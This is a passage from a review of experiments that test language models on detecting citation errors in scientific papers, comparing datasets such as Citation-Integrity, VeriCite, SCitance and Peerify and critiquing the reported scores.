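In the three-label version, "accurate" includes the indirect citations, "irrelevant" stays separate, and "not accurate" covers everything else. A program that labeled every citation "accurate" would be correct about 64% of the time if the test portion had the same mix as the whole corpus.

Sarol and colleagues tested MultiVerS, a fact-checking model, after training it further on part of the corpus. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, giving them instructions and four worked examples but no further training. These tests date from February 2024, so the GPT scores are now mainly of historical interest.

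A keyword search picked 60 sentences from the reference, and a reranking model ranked them. MultiVerS was given the top 5, 10 or 20. The GPT models were given only the top 5, because longer inputs cost too much.

The search's top five sentences included only 28% of the evidence the annotators had marked, the top ten 40% and the top twenty 53%. But the annotators agreed little with each other on what counted as evidence, so some of the other sentences the search chose may have been just as useful.

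| Model | What it saw of the reference | F1, accurate | F1, not accurate | F1, irrelevant | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS, trained | Title and abstract | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 56% | 0.43 |
| | 5 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 58% | 0.50 |
| | 10 sentences | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 56% | 0.48 |
| | 20 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 59% | 0.52 |
| | Gold evidence | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 73% | 0.75 |
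| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 sentences | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 57% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 5 sentences | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 65% | 0.45 |

The trained model did slightly better when given retrieved sentences instead of the abstract, mostly on irrelevant references, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Giving it 20 sentences instead of 5 hardly helped.

Gold evidence had a much larger effect, raising macro-F1 from 0.52 to 0.75. About three quarters of that gain came from the "irrelevant" label, though. Annotators marked no evidence for irrelevant references, so the model may have been able to identify them from the missing passage alone. On the "not accurate" label, where the model had to compare two texts, gold evidence raised F1 only from 0.43 to 0.52. Better search would help, but this model would still misjudge many citations even when given the right sentences.

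GPT-4 had the highest accuracy without gold evidence, but its F1 score was 0.80 on accurate citations and only 0.09 on inaccurate ones. Sarol and colleagues considered GPT-4 unsuitable for practical use and preferred the trained model, which was less accurate overall but better at finding errors.

An editor would have found GPT-4 more useful than the 0.09 suggests. Its recall on accurate citations was 0.90, which together with the F1 of 0.80 implies a precision of about 0.72. If the test portion had the same mix of labels as the whole corpus, GPT-4's verdicts on 1,000 citations would look roughly like this:

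| | Flagged under either error label | Passed as accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty citation | 143 | 222 | 365 |
| Accurate citation | 63 | 572 | 635 |

GPT-4 therefore flagged about 39% of the faulty citations, but often gave them the wrong error label. Its scores imply that it answered "irrelevant" at least twice as often as the annotators did, and that it caught at least about three quarters of the truly irrelevant references. It almost never answered "not accurate" correctly.

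GPT-4's confusion of "not accurate" with "irrelevant" is understandable. When a reference is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim, annotators label the citation "not substantiate", which became "not accurate" when the labels were merged. A model that finds nothing about the claim in five sentences could easily call the citation "irrelevant" instead. Macro-F1 counts this as a complete miss, although the editor would still have received a warning. The more serious problem is that GPT-4 passed the other 61% of faulty citations.

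### The whole article or five sentences

The same group later tested newer models on the same corpus for the 2025 Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) compared two ways of presenting the reference. In one, the model received the citing paragraph and the full text of the reference. In the other, a program extracted the citing sentence, retrieved 50 sentences from the reference with a search model for medical text, and reranked them. The model judged the citation from the five highest-ranked sentences.

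Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with GPT-4o slightly behind. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 gave no meaningful results with full articles and did poorly with five sentences. Gemini's accuracy was 69% with either input, but it caught only 55 of 220 errors (25%) with the full article, compared with 113 (51%) with five sentences.

If the accuracy figure counts verdicts of "accurate" or "erroneous", the 58 additional errors detected must have come with about 58 additional false alarms. The three-step search made Gemini flag more citations without making it more accurate, which may still be what an editor wants. The 220 errors suggest a test set of about 560 to 600 citations. Gemini would then have wrongly flagged around 65 to 80 sound citations when given five sentences, making about four in ten of its flags false, compared with only 10 to 20 sound citations when given the whole article.

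The difference has two plausible explanations. A model reading a whole article may overlook the one sentence that conflicts with the statement. It may also find support that the search missed, and rightly accept citations that would look doubtful from five sentences alone. The matching accuracies suggest that both happened, but the published abstract has no breakdown by error type to confirm this.

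Sarol and colleagues then used the three-step search to audit 2,898 citations from 2,000 articles to the 100 most cited papers in an open archive of biomedical research. The search flagged 981 citations (34%), in 742 of the articles (37%). It flagged at least one citation for 98 of the 100 papers. They conclude in the abstract that the results confirm a high rate of quotation errors.

The audit is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Flagged citations are not confirmed errors, and in the test the same procedure missed half the errors and raised many false alarms. Gemini would also have flagged about a third of the citations in the test set, so the 34% mainly suggests that the audited citations resemble those in Citation-Integrity, which defines errors broadly.

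The figure of 98 references is even less informative. The audit included an average of 29 citations per reference. If the procedure wrongly flags one sound citation in five, the chance that it flags at least one of 29 sound citations is above 99%, so it would have flagged a citation to almost every reference even if all the citations had been correct.

No fuller account of the audit seems to have been published. The publication list of Kilicoglu, one of the audit's authors, has no full paper on the audit, but the list's newest entries are from 2025. It includes two related case studies from that year, one on automatically identifying distorted citations and one on how information spreads through them.

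### Better evidence in a corpus with closer agreement

He and colleagues designed their study partly in response to the poor search results on Citation-Integrity. They argue that ordinary citing sentences make bad search queries because they may include the citing authors' own additions, describe the finding from a different angle and combine several claims. In their system, GPT-5-mini first cuts the sentence down to the part that the citation covers, then rephrases it to begin with "The study" and joins separate claims with "and". GPT-5-mini also selects up to ten sentences from the full reference, and a second model judges whether the citation is accurate, a minor error or a major error.

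In that last role, they tried nine small models, which they trained on the corpus, and nine large language models, which they did not train further. When the models received the raw statement, with evidence taken from the abstract or found by searching with that statement, the best macro-F1 averaged 0.44 for the small models and 0.47 for the large ones. When the search used the rewritten statement, the average rose to 0.56 for both groups, about as high as with gold statements and gold evidence.

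The trained models scored about the same with three search methods that found 38%, 45% and 50% of the gold evidence on average, and improved only with the method that found 64%. The search on Citation-Integrity found at most 53%, so it may not have been good enough to improve the scores. That would fit the flat results between 5 and 20 sentences, although the two corpora differ too much to assume the same threshold.

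When the large models all received the same human-written statements and human-selected evidence, their macro-F1 ranged from 0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.75 for GPT-5-mini. Search can't explain this gap, so the models must have differed in how they compared the texts or where they set the boundaries between labels. The test set has only 144 citations, most of them accurate, so a few verdicts on rare errors can shift these scores considerably.

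### VeriCite: errors made to order

Some errors are too rare in real papers to study easily. Citation-Integrity has only 38 misquoted numbers among its 3,063 citations. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their dataset, VeriCite, by creating most of the errors themselves.

The 1,453 citations came from two existing sources, SciCiteVal and QASPER. SciCiteVal already had correct and distorted citations, and two language researchers sorted the distorted ones into more precise categories. QASPER has questions and answers about papers on language technology, along with the passages that support the answers. The researchers turned each answer into a correct citing sentence, then changed it to create a particular kind of error and wrote down why it was wrong.

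Each model received the citing sentence, the passage from the reference and the definitions of all the categories, and had to choose "correct" or one of nine types of error and give a short reason. The eight models were GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, two from DeepSeek and four from Qwen. The scores below are for thinking mode, in which a model generates reasoning before answering.

| Category | What is wrong | Citations | F1, GPT-6.1-sol | F1, range of all eight models |
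|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.82 | 0.78–0.86 |
| No evidence | Nothing in the reference supports the claim | 431 | 0.99 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Entity error | A name, place, method or similar detail is wrong | 116 | 0.55 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Opposite | The statement reverses the finding | 92 | 0.73 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Numeric error | A number is wrong | 85 | 0.86 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Over-generalization | The statement is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.53 | 0.28–0.53 |
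| Over-specific | The statement is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.35 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | 0.82 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Partial evidence | The reference supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.28 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | Any other error | 18 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.06 |

The models did best on claims with no support at all, which make up 45% of the errors. They also did well on wrong numbers when given the right passage. They did poorly on overstated, narrowed and partly supported claims, where the statement and the reference have a lot in common.

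A low score in the table doesn't always mean that a model missed the error. A model that labeled an entity error "over-generalization", for example, detected a problem but misclassified it. GPT-4's "irrelevant" verdicts raised the same difficulty, but with two error labels instead of nine.

Thinking mode raised macro-F1 over the ten labels by 13 points on average and helped most with over-generalized and over-specific claims. Six of the seven models that could run with and without it gained at least 12 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 47.3 with thinking and 49.0 without, and a second run gave nearly the same result.

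Liu and colleagues also merged the nine error labels to see how well the models distinguished correct citations from faulty ones. They report a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.97 for the eight models in thinking mode, but these figures are inconsistent with the scores for individual categories. Merging the error labels doesn't change which citations a model called correct, so the F1 for "correct" should stay the same. For GPT-6.1-sol it is 0.82, so even if the F1 for errors were perfect, the macro-F1, which is the average of the two, could be no higher than 0.91. The reported figure is 0.93. All eight models show the same discrepancy.

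If the category scores are right, GPT-6.1-sol distinguished correct from faulty citations about 85 to 90% of the time, not the reported 96%. Both figures are far above the accuracies on Citation-Integrity, but the tasks are very different. VeriCite supplies the relevant passage, and nearly half of its citation errors are easy to detect.

The labels also appear more consistent than those in Citation-Integrity, based on limited checks. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 on 15 of the SciCiteVal citations and 0.63 on 49 from QASPER. These samples are small, and recognising a deliberate distortion is probably easier than finding an accidental one in a full paper.

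Liu and colleagues found a published example of every category except "other", so the errors are not purely artificial. An article on electronic devices cited a study of how male moths choose between females, apparently because a fault in the system that links citations to papers had attached the moth study to thousands of unrelated articles. In a subtler case, researchers justified holding three focus groups by citing a paper as recommending that number, when it had only counted how many groups other studies used, from 1 to 96. Its authors later checked 205 articles that cited it and found this kind of misreading in 50.7% of them.

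A detector of unsupported claims should easily catch the citation of the moth study. The focus-group citation is harder to catch because the reference is on the right subject and contains the relevant numbers, but it doesn't recommend any of them.

### Why GPT-4 looked strict in one test and lenient in another

In Zhang and Abernethy's test, GPT-4 Turbo did not label 46 of 124 sound citations "fully substantiated", even when it saw excerpts. On Citation-Integrity, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only about one in ten sound citations but failed to flag most of the faulty ones. No published experiment has used the same model and prompt on both datasets, so an explanation for the difference has to come from comparing the designs of the two tests.

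The labels account for much of the contrast. Zhang and Abernethy's models could answer "partially substantiated" for a citation that seemed slightly flawed, which counted as a mistake if the citation was sound. The prompt for Citation-Integrity had no middle label. For a citation that seemed mostly fine, a model had to choose between accurate and faulty, and "accurate" is the more natural choice. The same judgment would then look strict in the first test and lenient in the second. The accuracy that Mocan and colleagues measured for their tool depended just as heavily on how they counted "partially supported".

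The types of error differ even more. Zhang and Abernethy's unsubstantiated pairs probably include many irrelevant references, which make up only 18% of the errors in Citation-Integrity. On this shared kind of error, the two results are fairly close. GPT-4 apparently caught three quarters or more of the irrelevant references in Citation-Integrity, and GPT-4 Turbo caught 84% of the unsubstantiated pairs when given excerpts.

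Most of the leniency on Citation-Integrity concerns the "not accurate" label. Etiquette cases make up 46% of it, and a model that only compares a statement with a reference has little chance of recognising them. These cases can't explain all of the leniency, because a model that missed only them would still have a recall of 54% on this label, whereas GPT-4's F1 of 0.09 probably means that it correctly labelled about one case in twenty. It must also have passed or mislabelled most of the contradictions, unsupported claims and oversimplifications. The VeriCite results are consistent with this, since even much newer models do far better on absent evidence than on partial evidence when the prompt is the same and no search for the passage is needed.

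The amount of text GPT-4 was given is a poor explanation for its leniency on Citation-Integrity. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, GPT-4 Turbo accepted more sound citations when it was given more of the reference, and in the Congress study Gemini caught fewer errors when it was given the whole article. Both results suggest that more text makes a model more accepting, so GPT-4 should have been especially strict on Citation-Integrity, where it was given only five sentences. The choice of sentences may have contributed to its leniency, because a search for text resembling the statement tends to return text that looks like support. But Gemini was also given only five sentences and caught half of the errors.

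The prompts also differed, but not in a way that obviously explains the difference in results. Zhang and Abernethy gave no examples. Sarol and colleagues gave four, three of them faulty citations, which should have encouraged GPT-4 to flag more. They tried only slight variations of their prompt and thought a better one might find more errors. Zhang and Abernethy also used different models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Swapping the prompts and models between the two datasets could measure these effects, and would cost little because both datasets are public.

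Even within one dataset, a model can be stricter about some errors than others. In VeriCite, a citing sentence says "300 more annotations" where the correct difference is 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked out the right number but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, although the label is "numeric error". Many editors would agree with Claude. In another case, Qwen-3.6-Plus noticed that "device learning" had replaced "machine learning" but dismissed it as a typo, when it was the error the model was supposed to report.

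GPT-6.1-sol made the opposite mistake with a sentence about a dataset of "user questions", Twitter posts and news articles. The cited passage describes training data for a program that recognises what users want, but does not mention questions. The annotators labelled the citation correct, though borderline, because they thought the program's purpose implied questions. GPT-6.1-sol answered "partial evidence" because the words were missing, much as GPT-4 Turbo had objected to the missing copper. Three of the eight models accepted the citation and five flagged it.

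## Experiments comparing abstracts, excerpts and whole papers

Several newer experiments, like Zhang and Abernethy's, keep the statements and labels fixed and change only what the model reads. Most use statements that people or models wrote or altered for testing, which limits what we can conclude from the scores.

### Statements made for testing

For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues asked annotators to write up to three short claims based on a citation sentence, without showing them the cited abstract. The expert who reversed some of the claims avoided obvious words such as "not" because a model could learn to treat them as a sign of a false claim. Two people independently labelled 232 pairs of a claim and an abstract, and their kappa was 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the students who read full papers for Citation-Integrity. Wadden and colleagues chose abstracts partly because earlier attempts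 to label whole documents had produced low agreement.

Alvarez, Bennett and Wang (2024), in *Zero-shot Scientific Claim Verification Using LLMs and Citation Text*, used the original citation sentences instead of the short claims written from them. Their dataset, SCitance, has 656 sentences: 251 that the abstract supports, 225 that it contradicts and 180 with not enough information. Each sentence in the first and third groups kept the label that a SciFact annotator had given to a shorter claim written from it, and nobody relabelled any of the 656 sentences.

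To make the contradictions, they had GPT-3.5 negate citation sentences by changing as few words as possible. In the sentence "Approximately 90% of SIDS deaths occur in infants aged less than 6 months old" (SIDS is sudden infant death syndrome), GPT-3.5 changed 90% to 10%, whereas GPT-4 inserted "do not", so they preferred GPT-3.5. They discarded negations whose length differed from the original's by more than 10%, and had GPT-4 check that the two sentences were opposites.

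Some of these negations are recognisable without the reference. When GPT-4 saw only the sentence and had to choose between "supports" and "contradicts", it was right about 70% of the time. That is roughly halfway between the score it would have got by always answering "contradicts" (about 53%) and its score with the abstract (88%). A model with some medical knowledge will rate the 10% figure as implausible whatever the abstract contains. Alvarez and colleagues nevertheless take the 70% as a sign that the negations contain no significant giveaways.

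Liu, Zhou and Labbe (2026), in *SciCiteVal*, used passages from the full text of the reference instead of abstracts. The dataset has 302 correct citations, 302 incorrect ones in five subcategories and 430 unrelated ones. As Mocan and colleagues note, the incorrect ones are controlled distortions and not errors from published papers. The three datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Statement | Source of the incorrect statements | Text behind the labels |
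|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Short claim written from a citation sentence | An expert reversed claims | Abstract |
| SCitance | Original citation sentence | GPT-3.5 negated sentences | Abstract |
| SciCiteVal | Citation sentence | Controlled distortions of several kinds | Passage from the full text |

### Why reversals are easier to detect than overstatements

VeriCite, which reuses SciCiteVal's citations, has simple examples of both errors. In one, the reference reports that a treatment affected symptoms, but the statement is that it had no effect. A single sentence of the reference is enough to contradict the statement. In another, the reference describes difficulties in analysing sentiment on Twitter, and the statement attributes them to all online social media. Nothing in the reference contradicts that, so the model has to detect that the evidence covers less than the statement does.

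The model must then decide whether the difference matters, which is hard because researchers often generalise from what they cite. If it is given the whole paper, it must also check that no other passage supports the broader version. General knowledge also helps less with overstated findings, because they often sound plausible and may even be true.

The scores fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues ran seven models on VeriCite without letting them reason first. The models' F1 scores were between 0.48 and 0.62 for reversed findings and between 0.03 and 0.33 for over-generalised ones. This measure also counts an error as missed if the model names it wrongly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the widest gap, 0.56 against 0.03, and reasoning raised its score on over-generalisations to 0.39.

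A high score on SciFact or SCitance therefore mostly shows that a model can notice when a statement contradicts its reference. Contradictions are a small share of citation errors in practice, accounting for only 92 of the 1,200 errors in Citation-Integrity.

### DeepSciVerify: the abstract first, then two excerpts

Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, built a system that reads the body of the reference only when the abstract doesn't settle the question. Its lead developers also worked on CITECHECK, the tool that looks up citations in catalogues. One model, A, judges the abstract, and another, P, judges excerpts from the full text. For a statement *c*, the rule is:

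- verdict = A(*c*, abstract), if that answer is "supports" or "contradicts"
- verdict = P(*c*, excerpts), if A answered "not enough information"

A is GPT-5.4 and P is the much older GPT-4. Suppose the altered statement is that about 10% of SIDS deaths occur in infants under six months. The system first extracts the reference's title and identifiers, then looks for the abstract in catalogues such as PubMed and OpenAlex. If the abstract gives 90%, GPT-5.4 should answer "contradicts", and the check ends.

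If the abstract mentions only that the risk is highest in early infancy, GPT-5.4 may answer "not enough information". The system then looks for a free copy of the whole paper, splits it into chunks and uses embeddings to find the two most similar to the statement. The altered number should hardly affect this search, because the rest of the sentence still resembles the right passage. The system gives GPT-4 the statement, the two excerpts and the abstract, and instructs it to treat the excerpts as the main evidence. If an excerpt includes the ages at death, GPT-4 can answer "contradicts". If neither excerpt settles the question, the final verdict is "not enough information".

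The length of the excerpts is unclear because Sadeghi and colleagues give the chunk size as 5,000 tokens in their description of the experiment but as 3,000 characters in their list of settings. Two chunks of 5,000 tokens would cover most of an ordinary article, while two of 3,000 characters come to under 1,000 words. The smaller size is more likely, because two of the larger chunks would exceed the limit of about 8,000 tokens in the standard version of GPT-4.

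The system found abstracts for 95% of the 412 papers cited in SCitance and full texts for 81%, far more than the 35% of biomedical references that Mocan and colleagues obtained. As a last resort, a language model searched the web for a copy. This supplied 80 of the 333 full texts and explains part of the difference. The sample probably helped too, since SciFact started from well-regarded journals and articles with at least ten citations.

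Stopping early saves time, as fetching a full text took 12.5 seconds on average and sometimes over a minute. But if the abstract seems to support a statement, the system never checks the body of the paper, which might contain a condition the statement leaves out or a result that conflicts with it. The system could miss the error in the geology paper that left out the condition about plagioclase this way. SCitance can't be used to measure this risk, because its labels aren't based on the body of the paper either.

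### How cautious the models were

Before choosing models for the two stages, Sadeghi and colleagues gave four of them the abstracts for 565 SCitance statements. The differences in the models' behaviour are still informative, although newer versions have since come out. The table shows recall for each label. Where a cell gives only an upper limit, it follows from the other results they report.

| Model | Supports | Contradicts | Not enough information |
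|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 86% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | at most 90% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | at most 71% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 was the most cautious, answering "not enough information" for 33% of the 216 supported statements (about 71). Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, answering "supports" for 34% of the statements whose abstracts had no evidence either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly on both kinds of statement.

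Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 did worse on supported statements than a model several years older. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 withholds judgement when the abstract is even slightly incomplete. They don't explain why, but how SCitance was labelled may be part of the reason.

SCitance's labels come from short claims but apply to whole citation sentences. The sentence about IL-6 in the SciFact material, for example, also calls for research on a signalling pathway in fat tissue, which the abstract of a paper on IL-6 need not mention. A model that requires support for the entire sentence will answer "not enough information", which is scored as an error. GPT-4 Turbo had the same problem with the sentence about Greenland, Svalbard and South China. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent overcaution may therefore come from reading the full sentence carefully.

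GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort when it judged abstracts for the staged system, which may have contributed to the result. Zhang and Abernethy's test had a similar result: when judging from abstracts, GPT-4o accepted far fewer sound citations than the older GPT-4 Turbo did. Two comparisons are not enough to conclude that newer GPT models are generally stricter.

This caution is harmful if the model is only ever given the abstract, but useful in a staged system, where "not enough information" leads to a closer look. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore chose GPT-5.4 for the abstracts. They chose GPT-4 for the excerpts because its recall was the most even.

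### The results on 91 statements

Sadeghi and colleagues set aside the 91 test statements until the design was final. They report micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every statement gets exactly one label. The numbers of correct answers in the table were worked out from their percentages.

| System | Abstract only | With access to the full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 (74 of 90) | 81.3 (74 of 91) |
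| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 (67 of 90) | 79.1 (72 of 91) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 (67 of 90) | 75.8 (69 of 91) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 (73 of 90) | 82.4 (75 of 91) |
| DeepSciVerify | | 86.7 (78 of 90) |

GPT-4's score seems to fall slightly with full-text access, but it apparently gave 74 correct answers in both tests. The abstract-only total is one statement short, perhaps because a call to the model failed or its answer was unreadable. GPT-5.4 gained the most from the full text, as expected, since it most often labelled the abstract insufficient.

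Most of the difficulty comes from the third label. When the models were given only statements labelled "supports" or "contradicts" and had to choose between those two labels, all four scored between 86.5 and 93.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that full text works best when a system uses it selectively, but their comparison doesn't test that. By their description, the single models in the right-hand column also consulted the full text only after answering "not enough information" from the abstract. DeepSciVerify differs by handing the undecided statements to a different model. GPT-5.4 got 72 right when it handled both stages, and DeepSciVerify got 78 right with GPT-4 in the second stage. If the excerpts were the same, the improvement came from the change of model.

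### Whether the gain is real

DeepSciVerify scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-4 did when given abstracts, a difference of four statements. Sadeghi and colleagues advise caution because the test set is small, but note that the gain is consistent across their three measures. This consistency adds little evidence, since all three measures are calculated from the same answers to the same statements.

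A lead of four statements is too small to rule out luck. In the most favourable case, DeepSciVerify was right on every statement GPT-4 got right, plus four others. If the two systems were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same system one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land on the same side. If they disagreed on more than four statements, the evidence is weaker still.

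The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the design. Alvarez and colleagues got 80.1 from GPT-4 with abstracts on the same test set, about two statements fewer than Sadeghi and colleagues got. The discrepancy is larger for DeepSciVerify. Its first stage gave definite verdicts on 61 statements, got 57 of them right, and passed the other 30 to the next stage. If the system had stopped there and reported "not enough information" for those 30, it would have had between 70 and 73 correct answers. GPT-5.4 had 67 in the separate abstract-only test. Different settings may explain the difference, but it is about as large as the gain.

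A more basic problem with the labels is that SciFact's annotators saw only abstracts, so every SCitance statement labelled "supports" or "contradicts" has its evidence in the abstract. For these statements, the full text can help only a model that misjudged the abstract. DeepSciVerify's second stage reached correct verdicts on 13 undecided statements, and the annotators had found the evidence for all 13 in the abstract. GPT-4 also saw the abstract in that stage, so it may not have needed the excerpts. Sadeghi and colleagues could have tested this by giving GPT-4 the undecided statements with only the abstract.

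Annotators assigned the label "not enough information" from the abstract alone, so reading further can only lower the score on statements with that label. If the abstract has no evidence but the results section does, a system that finds it and answers "supports" is marked wrong. The first stage made four errors in total, so at least 13 of the 17 test statements labelled "not enough information" reached the second stage, where nine kept the right label. The second stage gave seven wrong definite verdicts, and at least four of them, possibly all seven, were therefore on statements with this label.

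Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the verdicts scored as wrong to imperfect retrieval or interpretation. That is possible, but some of these verdicts may be correct readings of the paper. If all seven were, the system's real accuracy would be about 95%. An expert could settle this in an afternoon by reading seven papers. SCitance tests whether a system reproduces judgements about abstracts, so it can't measure how much the rest of a paper helps.

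### Two ways to choose excerpts

Sadeghi and colleagues also tried replacing the embedding search with a language model. They numbered the lines of the paper, cut it off at a maximum length and had GPT-5.4 pick the most relevant ranges of lines. Because the model returned only line numbers, it could not invent a passage.

| How the system chose excerpts | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | "Supports" against the other two labels |
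|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 86.7 | 81.5 | 88.9 |
| Language model | 83.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

The embedding search did better by three statements in micro-F1 and by five in the last column. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, the language model tended to choose passages that were on the right topic but not strong evidence, so GPT-4 answered "supports" too often.

Three statements from SCitance are a poor reason to prefer embeddings, because other explanations are just as plausible. Cutting off a long paper may have removed some of the evidence. A language model that is good at finding support in the body of a paper would also produce more "supports" verdicts on statements labelled from the abstract, and these would count as errors. A system whose excerpts came from a language model did well on He and colleagues' corpus, where annotators had marked evidence in the full text.

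### Peerify: whole manuscripts and ten passages

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, made a larger comparison on a related task. They used models to check claims about machine learning papers, including claims by peer reviewers, against the manuscripts. The task involves no citations, but it is much the same as checking one, because the model compares a sentence with a scientific paper. Each of five models received either the whole manuscript or ten retrieved passages with a median length of 133 words.

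One test used 500 claims taken from the manuscripts, so "supported" was always the right answer. For these claims, the models also received the one paragraph known to contain the support. Another test used 800 claims from real reviews. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had labelled these by comparing them with the manuscript, and a person had settled their disagreements. The table shows accuracy. The retrieved passages were selected by embedding search and reranking.

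| Model | True claims: whole manuscript | True claims: ten passages | True claims: right paragraph | Reviewers' claims: whole manuscript | Reviewers' claims: ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 44.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.2% | 85.2% | 95.8% | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 29.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 81.4% | 87.2% | 17.1% | 38.5% |
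| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3% | 86.0% | 81.6% | 17.0% | 22.8% |

All five models did better with ten passages than with the whole manuscript, on both kinds of claim. The difference was largest for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Four of the models did better still with only the relevant paragraph, so finding the relevant part is much of the difficulty of a long text. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with ten passages, perhaps because it needed the surrounding context.

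The 500 true claims are the closest to ordinary citing statements because they report what a paper contains. But they can measure only false alarms, so a program that always answered "supported" would score 100%. The test doesn't show whether ten passages help a model find errors.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues read 150 of the false alarms, or mistakes on true claims, that models made when given retrieved passages. In 55% of them, the model had the right passage but marked the claim down because the passage did not restate some detail, such as an exact count, word for word. In 36%, the search had missed the supporting passage, and the remaining 9% were unreadable answers. The most common mistake is the same strictness that GPT-4 Turbo showed over copper catalysts, although these models are much newer and had the right passage.

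The results on reviewers' claims depend heavily on the wording of the labels. GPT-5-mini chose the final label for 627 of the 800 claims (78%) when it worked as a labeller, but matched only 38% of the final labels when it worked as a checker with the whole manuscript. Many reviewers complain that something is missing from a paper. Under the labelling instructions, such a complaint is "supported" if the thing really is missing. The checking instructions lacked this rule and told the model to answer "not supported" when "the asserted content" is absent. A model could easily apply that instruction to a correct complaint. This probably explains much of the drop, which is far larger than any effect of showing GPT-5-mini more or less text.

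Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also labelled the 800 claims using only the authors' replies to the reviewers, not the manuscripts. These labels match the manuscript-based ones for 175 claims, and about 163 would match by chance given how often each label occurs, so an author's reply is evidently no guide to what the manuscript supports. No model got more than 38% right on 300 hand-labelled claims from this version, and neither whole manuscripts nor retrieved passages gave consistently better results.

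The Peerify results also don't fully fit the description of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as overconfident. As a labeller, it was more conservative than GPT-5-mini, often choosing "partially supported" or "not determined" where GPT-5-mini gave a definite verdict. On SCitance, it had been the boldest of four models. The two tests used different comparison models, labels and text lengths, so a model's caution in one test does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

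### Tools that read the whole reference

In direct comparisons so far, models have not checked citations better when given whole papers than when given well-chosen excerpts. In Peerify, models rejected more true claims when given the whole paper. In the test by Sarol and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed more errors. These results may not hold for stronger models, since Gemini 1.5 Pro is old and Peerify used small or inexpensive models.

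Some developers already rely on the model to find the evidence itself, as Mocan and colleagues do in their tool's default mode. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar design, in which GPT-5.1 picks out up to ten important statements from a manuscript and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each one against the full PDF of the cited paper. Gemini is told to use only that paper, which should limit the kind of guessing from general knowledge that let GPT-4 judge SCitance sentences without their abstracts.

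The possible verdicts are "supported", "weakly supported", "partially supported", "contradicted" and "unrelated". None fits a reference that is on topic but doesn't contain the claim. GPT-4 seems to have confused this case with irrelevance on Citation-Integrity.

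## Prompted models compared with models trained for the task

Most of the checkers described so far are general-purpose models prompted with written instructions. Developers can instead fine-tune a model by training it further on pairs of statements and sources that people have labelled. A prompted model gets only a sentence or two defining "partially substantiated", while a fine-tuned one is trained on many examples of how annotators applied the label. But labelled citation errors are scarce, and a fine-tuned model can also learn quirks of its dataset that are unrelated to whether a citation supports its statement.

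Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and needs expensive hardware. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that freezes the weights and learns a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 16 columns, and A has 16 rows, training changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A variant called QLoRA also compresses W, so consumer hardware can train small models.

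### Claims from SciFact

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on two datasets. The first has 1,182 SciFact claims, each paired with an abstract. The second, which Huang and colleagues call NealSmith, has 222 real citations from Smith and Cumberledge's random sample.

They prompted four large models: Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. With LoRA, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1. They also trained two older, much smaller models, T5 and SciBERT. SciBERT has about 110 million parameters, but its developers trained it on scientific papers from the start.

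Every model chose between "support", "contradict" and a neutral label, which in SciFact means that the abstract doesn't settle the claim. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, when the models read abstracts. The prompts included no worked examples.

| Model | Support | Contradict | Neutral | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, prompted | 89.6 | 85.6 | 79.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 89.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 84.4 |
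| Qwen 7B, prompted | 63.2 | 9.1 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
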